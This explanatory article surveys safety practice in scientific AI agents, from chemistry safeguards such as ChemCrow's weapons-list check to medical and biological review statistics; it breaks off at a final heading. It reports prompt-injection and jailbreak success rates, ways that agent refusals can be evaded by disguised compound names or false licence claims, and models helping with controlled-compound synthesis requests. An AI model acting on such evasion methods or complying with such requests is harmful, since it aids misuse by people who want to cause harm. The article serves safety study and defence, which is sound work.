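# How scientists who build AI agents handle AI safety

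## What are scientists' AI agents, and what counts as safety practice?

A scientific AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans the steps of a research task, runs scientific software or equipment to carry them out, and acts on the results. Chemists, biologists, medical researchers and geoscientists have built such agents. They differ from chatbots mainly in the size of the job they do. According to *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), the user sets a high-level goal, such as finding candidate drugs for a disease, and the agent breaks it into tasks, gathers information, runs virtual experiments and combines the results.

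The people who build AI agents for science are often domain scientists, or researchers trained in a field such as chemistry or medicine. AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, is a separate field with its own testing methods, many of them first developed on general-purpose chatbots. An agent that controls a laboratory robot can do kinds of damage that a chatbot can't, so it matters how many of those methods its builders know.

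### From language model to agent

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) calls the language model on its own the base model. The harness is the instructions, tools, memory and control software that turn the model into an agent. Some papers call this a "scaffold" instead. The base model and harness together form the composed agent, which is what people use. In many scientific systems, the builders leave the base model unchanged and work only on the harness.

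Tools are what make an agent scientific. In *ToxPipe*, a toxicology system, a tool is a snippet of Python code with a description, which an agent can call to fetch, say, a chemical's solubility or the diseases associated with it. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes chemistry tools ranging from a calculator for reaction quantities to the controller of a robotic synthesis platform. A bad call can therefore produce anything from a wrong number to a wrong physical action by the robot.

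Most of these agents run in a loop like the one *ReAct* (2022) introduced. The model writes a "thought", which is reasoning that changes nothing outside the model, and then an action, which usually names a tool and its input. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation as an "observation". The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or the harness ends the loop under a stopping rule.

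In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) published logs from a chemistry agent with 29 tools. The log for one harmless exam question shows the whole cycle. The question describes a mixture of two common solvents, DMSO and acetonitrile. A nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which detects the hydrogen atoms in a sample, gives signals for the two solvents in the ratio 1 to 3. The agent has to find the ratio of their concentrations.

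The base model was GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. Its first thought was a plan: find out how many hydrogen atoms each molecule contributes. Its first action was a call to a tool that converts a chemical name into SMILES, a way of writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. The observation came back with the structure of DMSO, from which the model counted six hydrogens. A second call gave acetonitrile, with three. Signal strength is proportional to concentration times hydrogen count, so the model wrote

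(6 × [DMSO]) / (3 × [acetonitrile]) = 1/3

and this is correct. The left side simplifies to twice the concentration ratio, so the ratio is 1:6. The agent's answer was 1:9. The plan was sound, both tool calls worked, and the model slipped on one line of school algebra. Nothing in the output marked the answer as doubtful.

### Four meanings of "safety"

Whether that wrong ratio is a safety problem depends on what "safety" means. People who write about scientific agents use the word for at least four different aims, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the others.

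One aim is to prevent misuse, where a user who wants to do harm asks the agent for help. This is difficult because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can serve both good and bad ends. Lee and colleagues tested chemistry and biomedical agents with 50 requests to change a compound in ways that would make it more harmful, such as more toxic or corrosive, so a competent answer counted as a failure.

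Preventing accidents is a different task because nobody involved intends harm. Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) introduced the early chemistry agent ChemCrow in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*. They warn that trying out an agent's recommendations in the lab may cause an accident. Refusing to answer is seldom the remedy, because the user needs the hazard information. Sometimes the agent also needs to stop.

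An attack can also come from someone other than the user, in which case the scientist using the agent is the victim. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry, so that the agent will follow them. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (2026), a set of simulated attacks on chemistry and materials agents, includes attacks that insert someone else's task into the agent's observations. These succeeded in 81 of 384 trials, or 21.1%.

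The wrong solvent ratio belongs to the last category, silent errors, which are wrong results that look plausible and raise no warning. Yu and colleagues' logs contain another kind, in which a web search tool reported that silicon has the lowest electron affinity of four elements (it is calcium) and the agent passed this on as its answer. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for the habits behind such errors in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the reasoning traces, the agent gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it. An agent can ignore evidence and still reach the right answer, so this figure is not an error rate. The study has two other limits: a language model did the labelling, and the agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025. But the finding explains why silent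 errors are hard to catch, since a test that scores only final answers cannot detect careless reasoning that happened to produce the right one.

The aims can conflict. A toxicologist's ordinary questions look a lot like a poisoner's, so a system strict enough to refuse the poisoner may also refuse the toxicologist. Declining legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal.

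### How AI safety researchers test

The simplest safety test is the static benchmark, a list of questions or tasks that stays the same however the system answers. Its strength is that anyone can run the same list on two systems and compare them. But it doesn't rephrase a request and try again, as a determined person would.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. In human red teaming, the testers are specialists or paid members of the public. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that human attackers are inventive but expensive, and that crowdsourced attacks tend to be variations on a template.

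Automated red teaming uses software, often a second language model, to write the attacks. Each attack costs far less than one written by a person. Purpura and colleagues note that this method still needs a way to judge the responses, such as a keyword list, a trained classifier or another language model.

An adaptive attack uses the system's last reply to revise its next attempt. In the common automated version, one model attacks, another scores the system's reply, and the attacker receives the score before the next round. Adaptive attacks can find weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses.

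In a prompt-injection test, the tester plants instructions in a document or a tool's output and checks whether the agent follows them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a real-world example, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially crafted email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

A guardrail is a separate check that screens an agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Guardrails are defences, but testers have to examine them too. Qi and colleagues place them throughout the agent's loop, from filters on incoming text to permission gates in front of the tools. Guardrails offer only limited protection. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, a detector for injected prompts cut the success rate of attacks through observations and memory from 25.9% to 19.1%.

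Finally, developers publish safety reports, often called "system cards", which describe what they tested and what they found. This practice is patchy even in the AI industry. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025, only four of which had a system card for the agent itself. The index leaves out specialised products, so it contains no purpose-built scientific agents, but it shows the industry practice that scientists could have copied.

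Most of these tests report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a system complies with. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* tested direct harmful requests on agents built on four base models, with 96 trials each. The agents complied in 111 of the 384 trials, an attack success rate of 28.9%. The rate differed widely between models. The agent built on Google's Gemini complied in 5 of its 96 trials (5.2%), and the one built on the Chinese model DeepSeek complied in 41 (42.7%).

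The reported rate of harmful responses depends on the counting rule as well as the model. For their single-message tests, Lee and colleagues put each request to the system three times and counted a success if any response was harmful. If a system complies 10% of the time, independently on each try, the chance of at least one harmful response in three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Two careful papers could therefore report 10% and 27% for the same agent. The rate also depends on what counts as harmful, which Lee and colleagues left to three automated judges, all running on the same model. They concede that harmful success is hard to assess without expertise in the field.

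Red teaming is even more loosely defined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found no agreed definition and no standard way to report results. In some exercises crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while others lasted six or seven months. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. A chemist who wanted to red-team an agent in 2024 would therefore have had trouble finding an accepted method to follow.

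### The sciences' own safety traditions

Domain scientists already had safety practices of their own. Laboratories admit only people with proper training, a rule that Bran and colleagues describe as a worldwide standard. Biosafety committees review work with dangerous organisms before it begins, and research ethics boards do the same for studies on people.

Clinical trials go further, at least in principle, because investigators can write down in advance which harms they will record and when. *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening* reviewed 24 trials, of which 14 had published protocols. In 7 of those 14, the final paper departed from the protocol in how it reported harms. One protocol called for recording adverse events at 3, 6 and 12 months, but the paper gave only the 3-month figures. The reviewers could spot these departures because the plans had been written down.

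Among established practices, data validation bears most directly on silent errors. Before training a predictive model, chemists are supposed to check their data for quality problems and choose carefully which part to hold back for testing. *ChemLint* now offers those checks through a chat interface and records every operation.

A safety measure in a scientific agent may not draw on AI safety research at all. A hazard warning attached to a synthesis plan, for example, comes from good laboratory practice. It counts as safety work, but it isn't evidence that AI safety methods have spread.

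### Adopting, adapting, ignoring

A team adopts a safety practice when it applies an existing method, without changing the procedure, to the whole agent it has built. For example, it might give the agent a published list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate. Quoting the base model's scores doesn't count, because adding a harness to a model can change how safely it behaves.

Adapting a method means keeping its purpose and changing its contents to suit the field. For example, the red teamers may be chemists instead of crowdworkers, or the definition of success may require the chemistry to be right. *SciToolAgent* (2025), an agent for biology, chemistry and materials science, has an adapted guardrail. Its safety module applies the general idea of a separate safety check, and its catalogue of several hundred tools records each tool's safety level.

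Showing that builders ignored a safety practice is much harder, because it takes evidence both that the practice was relevant to their agent and that they left it out. A paper that never mentions the practice doesn't establish both. Staufer and colleagues handle this problem well in their index by writing "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that something was absent.

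In medicine, what researchers do and what they report can differ widely. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a check of 56 clinical trials against their protocols. In every trial, the investigators had arranged for the staff enrolling patients not to know which treatment came next, a basic protection against bias. Only 42% of the published papers mentioned this protection, so a reader relying on the papers alone would have concluded that most of the trials lacked it.

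There is no reason to expect the same percentage for AI agents, and the lack of any mention of testing in a paper is not evidence that it took place. But the trials show that a count of papers measures only reported testing, and that the actual amount may be higher. Reporting is still worth measuring, because another laboratory that wants to use a published agent can't learn anything from a test that nobody wrote up.

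## How many papers report any safety work?

Several teams have reviewed papers on scientific AI and counted how many describe safety work. The counts below come from medicine and biology, and the shares range from under 2% to about a third. Much of that range is due to the teams counting different things.

### Medical agents

The most direct count covers medical agents. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) graded 49 papers published between October 2023 and June 2025 on 29 features. One feature was "safety guardrails and adversarial robustness", meaning defences against harmful behaviour, whether provoked or accidental. On this feature, three papers (6%) earned the top grade, 14 (29%) a partial grade and 32 (65%) the lowest.

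The top grade required several layers of safeguards, automated detectors, testing with attacks and a quick way to fix the problems found. Papers with a single filter, or with people checking outputs unsystematically, got the partial grade. Papers got the lowest grade if they had no explicit mechanism or claimed one without giving a procedure or an evaluation. Some of the 32 teams may therefore have built a safeguard but described it in too little detail to count.

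One of the three top-graded systems was Polaris, which talks to patients. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a main conversational agent backed by specialist agents that make safety checks. More than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians tested it by playing patients. Most research groups could not run a test of that size, and an early prototype may not need one.

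But Vatsal and colleagues gave 39 of the same 49 papers the top grade for benchmarks and simulations, so most of these authors knew how to run a serious evaluation. They mostly used that skill to test whether the system gave good answers. Systems also rarely let a person step in while the agent was working. About 12% of the papers had this feature in full, and 86% did not have it at all.

The medical papers did best on privacy among the four features that the team grouped under safety and ethics, with about 18% earning the top grade and 28% a partial one. They did worst on compliance with regulations, where 86% got the lowest grade. Doctors have worked under health regulations for much longer than with language models, so unfamiliarity with AI safety can't be the whole reason for thin reporting.

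The sample has only 49 papers, so each one changes these shares by two percentage points. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents published between January 2022 and July 2026, a set they call provisional, and concluded that most authors concentrate on measures such as accuracy. They write that safety, the agent's intermediate steps and the evidence behind its answers are "evaluated less consistently". This is a judgement rather than a percentage, so it can't confirm the 6%. But it draws on eleven times as many studies and extends a year later, so the result from Vatsal and colleagues is less likely to be a quirk of a small or old sample.

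### Medical systems more broadly

A looser definition gives a higher figure. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 studies, published between January 2024 and May 2026, of health care AI systems that look up material such as clinical guidelines before they answer. Not all of these systems are agents. Of the 157 studies, 45 (28.7%) included a formal safety evaluation, meaning that the researchers measured safety or harm as an outcome. Discussing risks or measuring only accuracy wasn't enough.

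Only five of those 45 studies, or 3.2% of the 157, concentrated on harmful content, crises, adversarial attacks or misuse. In 22, the main safety measure was a rating of safety, harm or clinical risk that experts, users or a language model gave as part of a wider scoring sheet. Another 10 measured clinical consequences, such as failing to spot that a drug is unsafe for a patient or judging an urgent case less urgent than it is. Six treated invented or unsupported content as a safety problem, and two dealt with public-health misinformation. Zhao and colleagues assigned each study to one main type, so a few others may also have tested for misuse.

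The other 40 studies aren't necessarily worse. For a system that advises doctors, an unsafe prescription is a more common danger than a malicious user, so a team with a small budget could sensibly test for it first. But the breakdown shows that the 28.7% isn't the share of medical teams that red-team their systems.

The figure may also overstate how common safety work is. Zhao and colleagues were studying evaluation methods, so they included only studies that reported some evaluation, and their search terms included words for safety testing. Their sample therefore probably contains more safety work than a random selection of retrieval systems would. The quality of the ratings is uncertain too. Human raters took part in 94 of the 157 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed, and an average safety score doesn't mean much if two doctors would score the same answer very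 differently.

But these authors may have done safety work without reporting it, as the clinical trial authors did with their protection against bias. Of the 157 studies, 49 used real patient data, and only 23 of those reported that an ethics board had approved the work, exempted it or waived review. Ethics review is often compulsory in research on patients, so at least some of the other 26 teams probably went through it and didn't report it.

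Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) reviewed a wider and older sample in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*. They searched in January 2025 and included 247 studies that evaluated language models in health care, whether or not the model was part of an agent. They sorted the results under headings from a Japanese government guideline on AI in business. Of the 247 studies, 143 (57.9%) reported results on accuracy, 23 (9.3%) on control of harmful information, two on privacy and none on security.

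Matsuoka and colleagues counted a topic only where a study gave a numerical result that they could extract, so a written account of a red-teaming exercise would not have counted. They also sorted results by keyword, which, for example, put a rating of how concise an answer was under "fairness and inclusiveness". A language model helped with the sorting, and the team checked its consistency automatically instead of comparing it with human judgements. They warn that errors are most likely in the rare categories, which include privacy and security. Sorting errors probably can't explain the gap between 143 studies and 23, but the count of exactly zero for security is less reliable.

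Fan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 519 health care studies that found a similar imbalance. Accuracy was the main measure in 95.4% of those studies. Only 1.2% looked at how well a model's confidence matched its performance, which a doctor would want to know when deciding whether to rely on an answer.

### Biological models

One figure in circulation is that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It probably comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 biological models in Epoch's database had any safeguards. They counted measures such as removing dangerous data before training, evaluating risks, refusing requests and restricting access. Their announcement doesn't give the number 375, but its figures are so close that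 a separate origin seems unlikely.

A larger count, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% had a documented safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards were general-purpose language models from big AI companies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the general-purpose models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% (about 17) of the rest.

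The samples behind the 2025 figure ("under 3%") and the 2026 figure (1.4%) are too different to show a decline. Villalobos and Atanasov gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, and they noted that the most capable models tend to have more safeguards. The 2026 team also searched for the many obscure models. Including those would lower the percentage even if every developer behaved as before.

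Testing before release was about as rare as safeguards. Epoch found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of the models and a test for dangerous capabilities for 2.3%. Of the models with such a test, 68% were general-purpose language models, which leaves roughly nine biological models.

Epoch counted something as a safeguard only if developers had taken concrete action, such as removing the genomes of dangerous viruses from the training data. Stating that a model's benefits outweigh its risks counted only as acknowledging the risk. Routine data cleaning didn't count as a safeguard, because its purpose is to make the model more accurate.

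The true share could be somewhat higher than 3.2%, because the method may have missed some safeguards. Language models extracted the information from the papers, and Epoch's staff checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. They fully reviewed only 72 notable models by hand, so most entries without a safeguard had no human check. The true share is unlikely to be many times higher unless the language models were very bad at extracting this information.

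The more serious limitation is that most of these systems are not agents. Protein engineering and small-molecule design make up nearly half of the database, and many of its models simply take a biological sequence or structure and return a prediction or a design. Epoch also includes agents that plan research or use biological tools, but the 3.2% figure covers all categories. Epoch removes the safeguard details from the public version of the database, so outsiders would have to request them to calculate a separate figure for agents.

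### When "not applicable" is a fair answer

Some models may not need a safeguard, but a figure such as 1.4% is calculated from all of them. Epoch's count therefore does not distinguish developers who neglected a risk from those who had no serious risk to deal with.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that carry a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer that the question is not applicable. Under the checklist's guidance, this answer means that the paper poses no such risk, which is a claim that readers can dispute.

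The claim would be hard to defend for some biological models. Epoch's categories include tools that predict how easily a virus spreads or whether it will resist drugs, and these have an obvious dual use. But "not applicable" makes sense if a team describes a model and releases neither the model nor the code, because the question is about release. Epoch found that 58% of the models came with public code for running them, and 23% with public weights, the learned numbers that let other people use a model without training it again.

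Protein design falls in between. A typical tool designs a protein to bind to a target the user chooses. Its developers may have tested it only on targets for new medicines and may sincerely expect no dual-use concern. That would accurately describe their experiments, but it would be less informative about the released tool, because other users will choose their own targets. Readers can't tell from a bare "N/A" whether the developers considered misuse. A sentence explaining why they expect none would let readers judge for themselves.

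### How companies compare

Companies don't set a high standard for reporting safety work. Staufer and colleagues found system cards for four of the 30 agents (13%) in their AI Agent Index, though the industry that makes these products has far more money and safety staff than a typical university laboratory.

Comparing the companies' 13% with the medical teams' 6%, or with the 35% that earned at least a partial grade, doesn't show which group does better, because the counts measure different things. A product can have working safeguards without a system card, and a medical paper could earn a partial grade from Vatsal and colleagues for a single filter. The only safe conclusion is that thorough public reporting on agents is unusual in both groups.

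Companies have a much better record on their base models (95% in Epoch's database). This comparison is also loose, because having a safeguard is not the same as publishing a system card. Still, a chemist who looked to industry at the end of 2025 would have found plenty of examples of safety reporting for language models but few for agents built from them.

Companies sell their agents to the public, while many scientific agents are prototypes. Of the 157 health systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 140 had been tested only offline, with no trial in a clinical workflow. A prototype that stays in the laboratory can't harm many people, so scientists arguably need to do less safety work than companies. This argument is much weaker once scientists publish their code, because they no longer control who runs it or what for.

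### Why the percentages don't combine

| Count | Sample | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vatsal and colleagues | 49 medical agent papers | October 2023 to June 2025 | Full: layered safeguards with attack testing. Partial: an isolated filter or unsystematic human review | 3 full (6%), 14 partial (29%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 157 retrieval-based health systems | January 2024 to May 2026 | Safety or harm measured as an outcome | 45 (28.7%) |
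| Matsuoka and colleagues | 247 studies of language models in health care | Search in January 2025 | A numerical result on harmful information | 23 (9.3%) |
| Villalobos and Atanasov | More than 360 biological models | Announced in 2025 | Any safeguard against misuse | Under 3% |
| Epoch AI | 1,196 biological models | Released since September 2024 | A concrete, documented safeguard | 3.2% (1.4% without general-purpose language models) |

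A combined rate for these three groups would depend mainly on how many obscure protein models Epoch had managed to find, because Epoch's models make up 85% of the total. Adding the 17 medical agent papers with a full or partial grade, the 45 health systems with a safety evaluation and the 38 or so biological models with a safeguard gives about 100 out of 1,402, or about 7%. That figure would also mix safeguards, which are part of a system, with evaluations, which test the system, and a team can do either without the other.

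The samples may also overlap. Google's AI Co-Scientist is in Epoch's biological database, and Fan and colleagues discuss it as a medical agent. Anyone merging the lists would have to remove duplicates, then regrade every remaining system under a single rule.

The ranking of fields also depends on what counts as safety work. The share is 28.7% in medicine and 3.2% in biology, but medicine's share also falls to 3.2% if only the five health studies that concentrated on harmful content, crises, attacks or misuse count. The exact match is a coincidence. Even within a single set of papers, the 49 on medical agents, the share with safety work is 6%, or 35% if partial grades count.

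None of these counts covers geoscience. The only chemistry they cover is in Epoch's database, which includes tools that design small molecules or plan how to make them. It would not include an agent that runs reactions for a materials laboratory and has no biological purpose. Evidence on both fields therefore has to come from individual papers, which can show what particular teams did but not how common those practices are.

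## How do chemists build safety into their agents?

Chemists had a public warning about misuse before they had agents. In August 2021, a scientist at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was preparing a talk for a closed online conference. He emailed a colleague for examples of how someone could misuse their technology, and suggested having the company's software design toxic compounds. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals (2024) reproduced the email in a set of slides.

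Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that their software designed many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than publicly known chemical warfare agents. The team hadn't expected this, because their training data contained no nerve agents.

These were only predictions, and the team didn't make any of the compounds. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), the researchers accepted that an attacker would still need expertise in chemistry or toxicology, but thought software like theirs greatly lowered the technical barrier. They also pointed out that hundreds of weakly regulated companies make chemicals to order. Their proposals included restricting access to commercial models, setting up hotlines for reporting misuse and teaching science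 students more ethics.

The software was a molecule generator rather than an agent, but the episode showed how little chemists had discussed misuse. One researcher told Chemistry World that some papers on new language models included more than a page on misuse, but that he had never seen such a section in a chemistry paper that used generative machine learning in the toxicity field. Shahar Avin, a risk specialist at the University of Cambridge, was more surprised by the drug-discovery community's shock than by the finding.

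ChemCrow and Coscientist are chemistry agents from 2023. ChemCrow's developers built safety checks into their agent, and Coscientist's developers tested how often theirs would help with dangerous requests.

### ChemCrow's checks

ChemCrow can plan a synthesis and send it to a laboratory robot. Bran and colleagues hard-coded two checks that run whenever a user asks for a synthesis, whether or not GPT-4, the base model, calls them.

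In one check, ChemCrow compares the molecule with official lists of chemical weapons and the chemicals used to make them. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the international ban, and the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops immediately.

If it isn't, ChemCrow calculates how closely the molecule resembles the listed ones. The measure, Tanimoto similarity, treats each molecule as a set of structural features. It divides the number of features that two molecules share by the number that appear in either:

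T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two molecules have 20 different features between them and share 7, their similarity score is 7/20, or 0.35. Any score above 0.35 triggers a warning but does not stop the agent. This threshold is cautious, so a warning may concern a molecule that is only loosely related to a weapon. When Bran and colleagues used ChemCrow to find a new light-absorbing molecule, the closest compound in the training data scored 0.385, and they still described their molecule as novel.

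The other automatic check looks up the molecule in PubChem, a public database, to see whether its official hazard classification is "explosive". If it is, the user gets a warning or an error.

Bran and colleagues put further safeguards in the prompt, such as an instruction to check safety information before going further with a task. A summary tool gathers PubChem's data on handling hazards, environmental risks and legal controls, and GPT-4 may fill any gaps as long as it says so. If the task passes the checks, the agent carries on and can include this information in its answer. Before a synthesis starts on the robot, ChemCrow asks the user for permission.

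A base model can disregard an instruction in its prompt, but a match on a list stops the run whatever the model has written. The list check should therefore be dependable for chemical weapons and their precursors, which it covers, but it wasn't designed for illegal drugs or ordinary poisons. A new compound can't trigger a stop, because nobody has listed it yet, and PubChem has no hazard classification for a molecule nobody has studied. The request for permission goes to the user, so it can prevent an accident but won't stop a user who intends harm.

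Bran and colleagues argued that extensive safeguards were "not currently essential" because ChemCrow's tools were already available separately. In their view, ChemCrow posed similar risks to those tools, and developers should reconsider only if new tools added notable dangers. But they also presented ChemCrow as a way for non-experts to use the tools, which weakens their argument. If it makes chemistry easier for well-meaning beginners, it may also make it easier for dangerous ones. Their evaluation couldn't show whether it does, because the four expert chemists graded ChemCrow's answers on chemistry, reasoning and completeness, not on its resistance to misuse.

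### Coscientist's dual-use study

Coscientist is an agent that searches the web, writes code and runs laboratory equipment. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023) tested whether it would start planning the synthesis of tightly controlled drugs and known chemical weapons. They identified the compounds in several ways, including common names, registry numbers and structural notation. They didn't carry out any of the syntheses.

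For four of the 11 requests (36%), the agent produced a synthesis plan and tried to look up how to run it. It refused the other seven, two straight away because it recognised a notorious common name and five only after searching the web for more information.

With a sample of only 11, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 65% even if the sample were random. The way the agent refused is more informative than the rate. A refusal that depends on a web search is fragile, and Boiko and colleagues warned that a user could defeat it by disguising the compound or lying about having a licence. They also expected the agent to do worse on unknown compounds. ChemCrow's list check shares that weakness, but it may handle disguised names better because it looks up a structure or registry number.

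The preprint covered all this in its main text, with a figure. The final version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Nature* that December. Its main text mentions the test in one sentence, which refers readers to a "brief dual-use study" in the supplement. Anyone counting safety work from main texts alone would find a general statement of concern and miss the results.

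The team also decided to withhold the full code and prompts until the US regulates AI and its scientific uses. They released a simpler version and gave the journal's reviewers access to the original. Withholding the original makes misuse harder, but it also prevents other scientists from repeating the dual-use study on the same system.

### SciGuard

*Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes SciGuard, a separate agent that sits between the user and the scientific software. SciGuard has written principles and databases of chemical hazards, and it searches a collection of laws for passages relevant to each request. It can run tools, such as a toxicity predictor, before it answers, asks for confirmation or refuses. Unlike ChemCrow's list check, which depends only on the molecule, SciGuard also tries to work out what the user wants the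 molecule for.

The team also built a test set, SciMT, with 432 harmful requests. Of these, 177 don't name a substance, and the other 255 come from 85 templates, each filled in three ways, with a substance's common name, its systematic chemical name or its structural notation. SciMT also includes 115 harmless requests to test for over-refusal, 60 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training), and questions on chemistry and law. A language model scored the answers for harmlessness out of 5, and people checked a sample of its scores.

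| System | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| ChemCrow on GPT-4 | 4.92 | 4.88 |
| SciGuard on GPT-4 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Mixtral alone | 4.63 | 2.85 |
| SciGuard on Mixtral | 4.91 | 3.43 |

The perfect scores are only a small improvement, because GPT-4 alone already scored close to the maximum on harmful requests. An average also doesn't show how bad the worst answers were. An average of 4.89 over 432 requests means a total loss of about 48 points, which could come from 48 slightly flawed answers that lost one point each or from 12 very bad ones that lost four each.

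SciGuard's protection also depends on its base model. When it ran on Mixtral, an open model, it did worse against jailbreaks than GPT-4 did with no guard. The same team built SciGuard and the benchmark used to test it, which is static and includes no adaptive attacks. SciGuard also relies partly on what users tell it, which, as He and colleagues acknowledge, may be false.

Their work exposed a gap in ChemCrow's safety checks. When they asked for substances with effects like those of a controlled medicine, ChemCrow supplied relevant information. Other chemistry test sets have followed SciMT, including *ChemSafetyBench* (2024), which covers controlled chemicals, and *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*.

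### Hazards that no list contains

Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, measured what similarity screening misses when a compound is new. They collected 132 cases in which authorities had placed a compound under legal control. For each case, they rebuilt the list of controlled substances as it stood before the compound was added, and checked whether a screen based on structure and physical properties would have flagged the compound. They set the screen to flag about 5% of ordinary compounds.

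In 25 cases the earlier list was too short to use. In the other 107, the screen caught 90 compounds (84%). It caught 57 of the 58 compounds that shared a scaffold, or core framework, with an earlier controlled substance, and 33 of the 49 (67%) that had a new scaffold. Adding predictions of biological activity didn't help, because the screen then picked up one compound it had missed but lost two it had caught.

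ChemCrow uses different lists and a different threshold, so 67% isn't its detection rate. But it relies on the same kind of comparison.

Shao and colleagues' system checks what the user wants to do as well as which compound they ask about. A small language model sorts requests into four types: describing a compound, protecting people from it, making or changing it, and obtaining it. Requests for description or protection go through even if the compound is dangerous. Requests to make or obtain a compound go through only if neither the screen nor the legal lists flag it. Otherwise, the system blocks them or holds them for review. A toxicologist could therefore ask about a poison's hazards without the system treating the question as an attempt to make it.

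The team tried 64 request templates on 492 compounds. The system blocked 93.9% of requests to make or obtain a risky compound and held the rest for review. It allowed 98.3% of requests for description or protection. Its main drawback was that it also blocked or held 25.1% of requests to make or obtain ordinary compounds. Most of these requests needed further checks on the compound's identity or source, so better records might lower that figure.

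The perfect catch rate may not hold in practice, because the team had already examined the 64 wordings during development, and someone trying to mislead the system would choose others. Shao and colleagues also have not yet tested the system with live laboratory tools.

Their audit of 22 language models makes a stronger case for checks outside the model. Without added protection, the models gave substantial practical help with 74.8% of requests to make or obtain compounds from a risk group. The team's wider collection consists mostly of medicines and psychoactive drugs, so this isn't a rate for chemical weapons. A model that recognises a controlled compound may still help someone make it. Models helped 73.2% of the time when they had mentioned the compound's legal status in a separate answer and 77.8% when they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

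### Censoring the training data

Checks around a model are of little use if people can remove them, as they can with open-source software. Campbell, Herington and White (2026) therefore propose altering the data before anyone trains a model on it, in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*. White also helped develop ChemCrow.

Campbell and colleagues alter the training data by keeping the measured values for sensitive compounds but swapping the molecules for similar ones. A model trained on this data learns the wrong relationship between structure and property in the sensitive region. The more obvious method is to leave out the dangerous compounds, but a model can often extrapolate from the remaining data, as the 2022 demonstration had suggested.

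They tested the idea on a harmless property, lipophilicity, which is how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. They treated the compounds with the highest values as if they were dangerous, trained a neural network on the altered data, and measured how well it ranked compounds it hadn't seen. The table gives the loss of accuracy at the strongest setting.

| Share of data treated as sensitive | Loss on sensitive compounds | Loss on other compounds |
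|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 12% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% |
| 90% | 113% | 60% |

A loss above 100% means the correlation between predicted and true rankings fell slightly below zero. Simply omitting the sensitive compounds didn't reduce accuracy on them in the 10% and 50% cases.

The owner of a dataset might accept a 12% loss to protect a small dangerous region, but a 60% loss would ruin the model for most legitimate purposes. The protection was also weakest with the 60% loss, because an attacker with about a tenth of the correct sensitive data could quickly retrain the model. The altered models resisted retraining better when half the data or less was sensitive.

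Censoring could also create a new danger. Chemists use toxicity predictions to avoid making harmful compounds by accident, and Campbell and colleagues stress that those predictions need to be accurate. Their method deliberately flattens predictions at the extreme, so a censored toxicity model might rate a very toxic compound as milder than it is, without alerting the user. The team hasn't tested the method on toxicity data, so the size of this risk is unknown.

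### Did later agents keep ChemCrow's checks?

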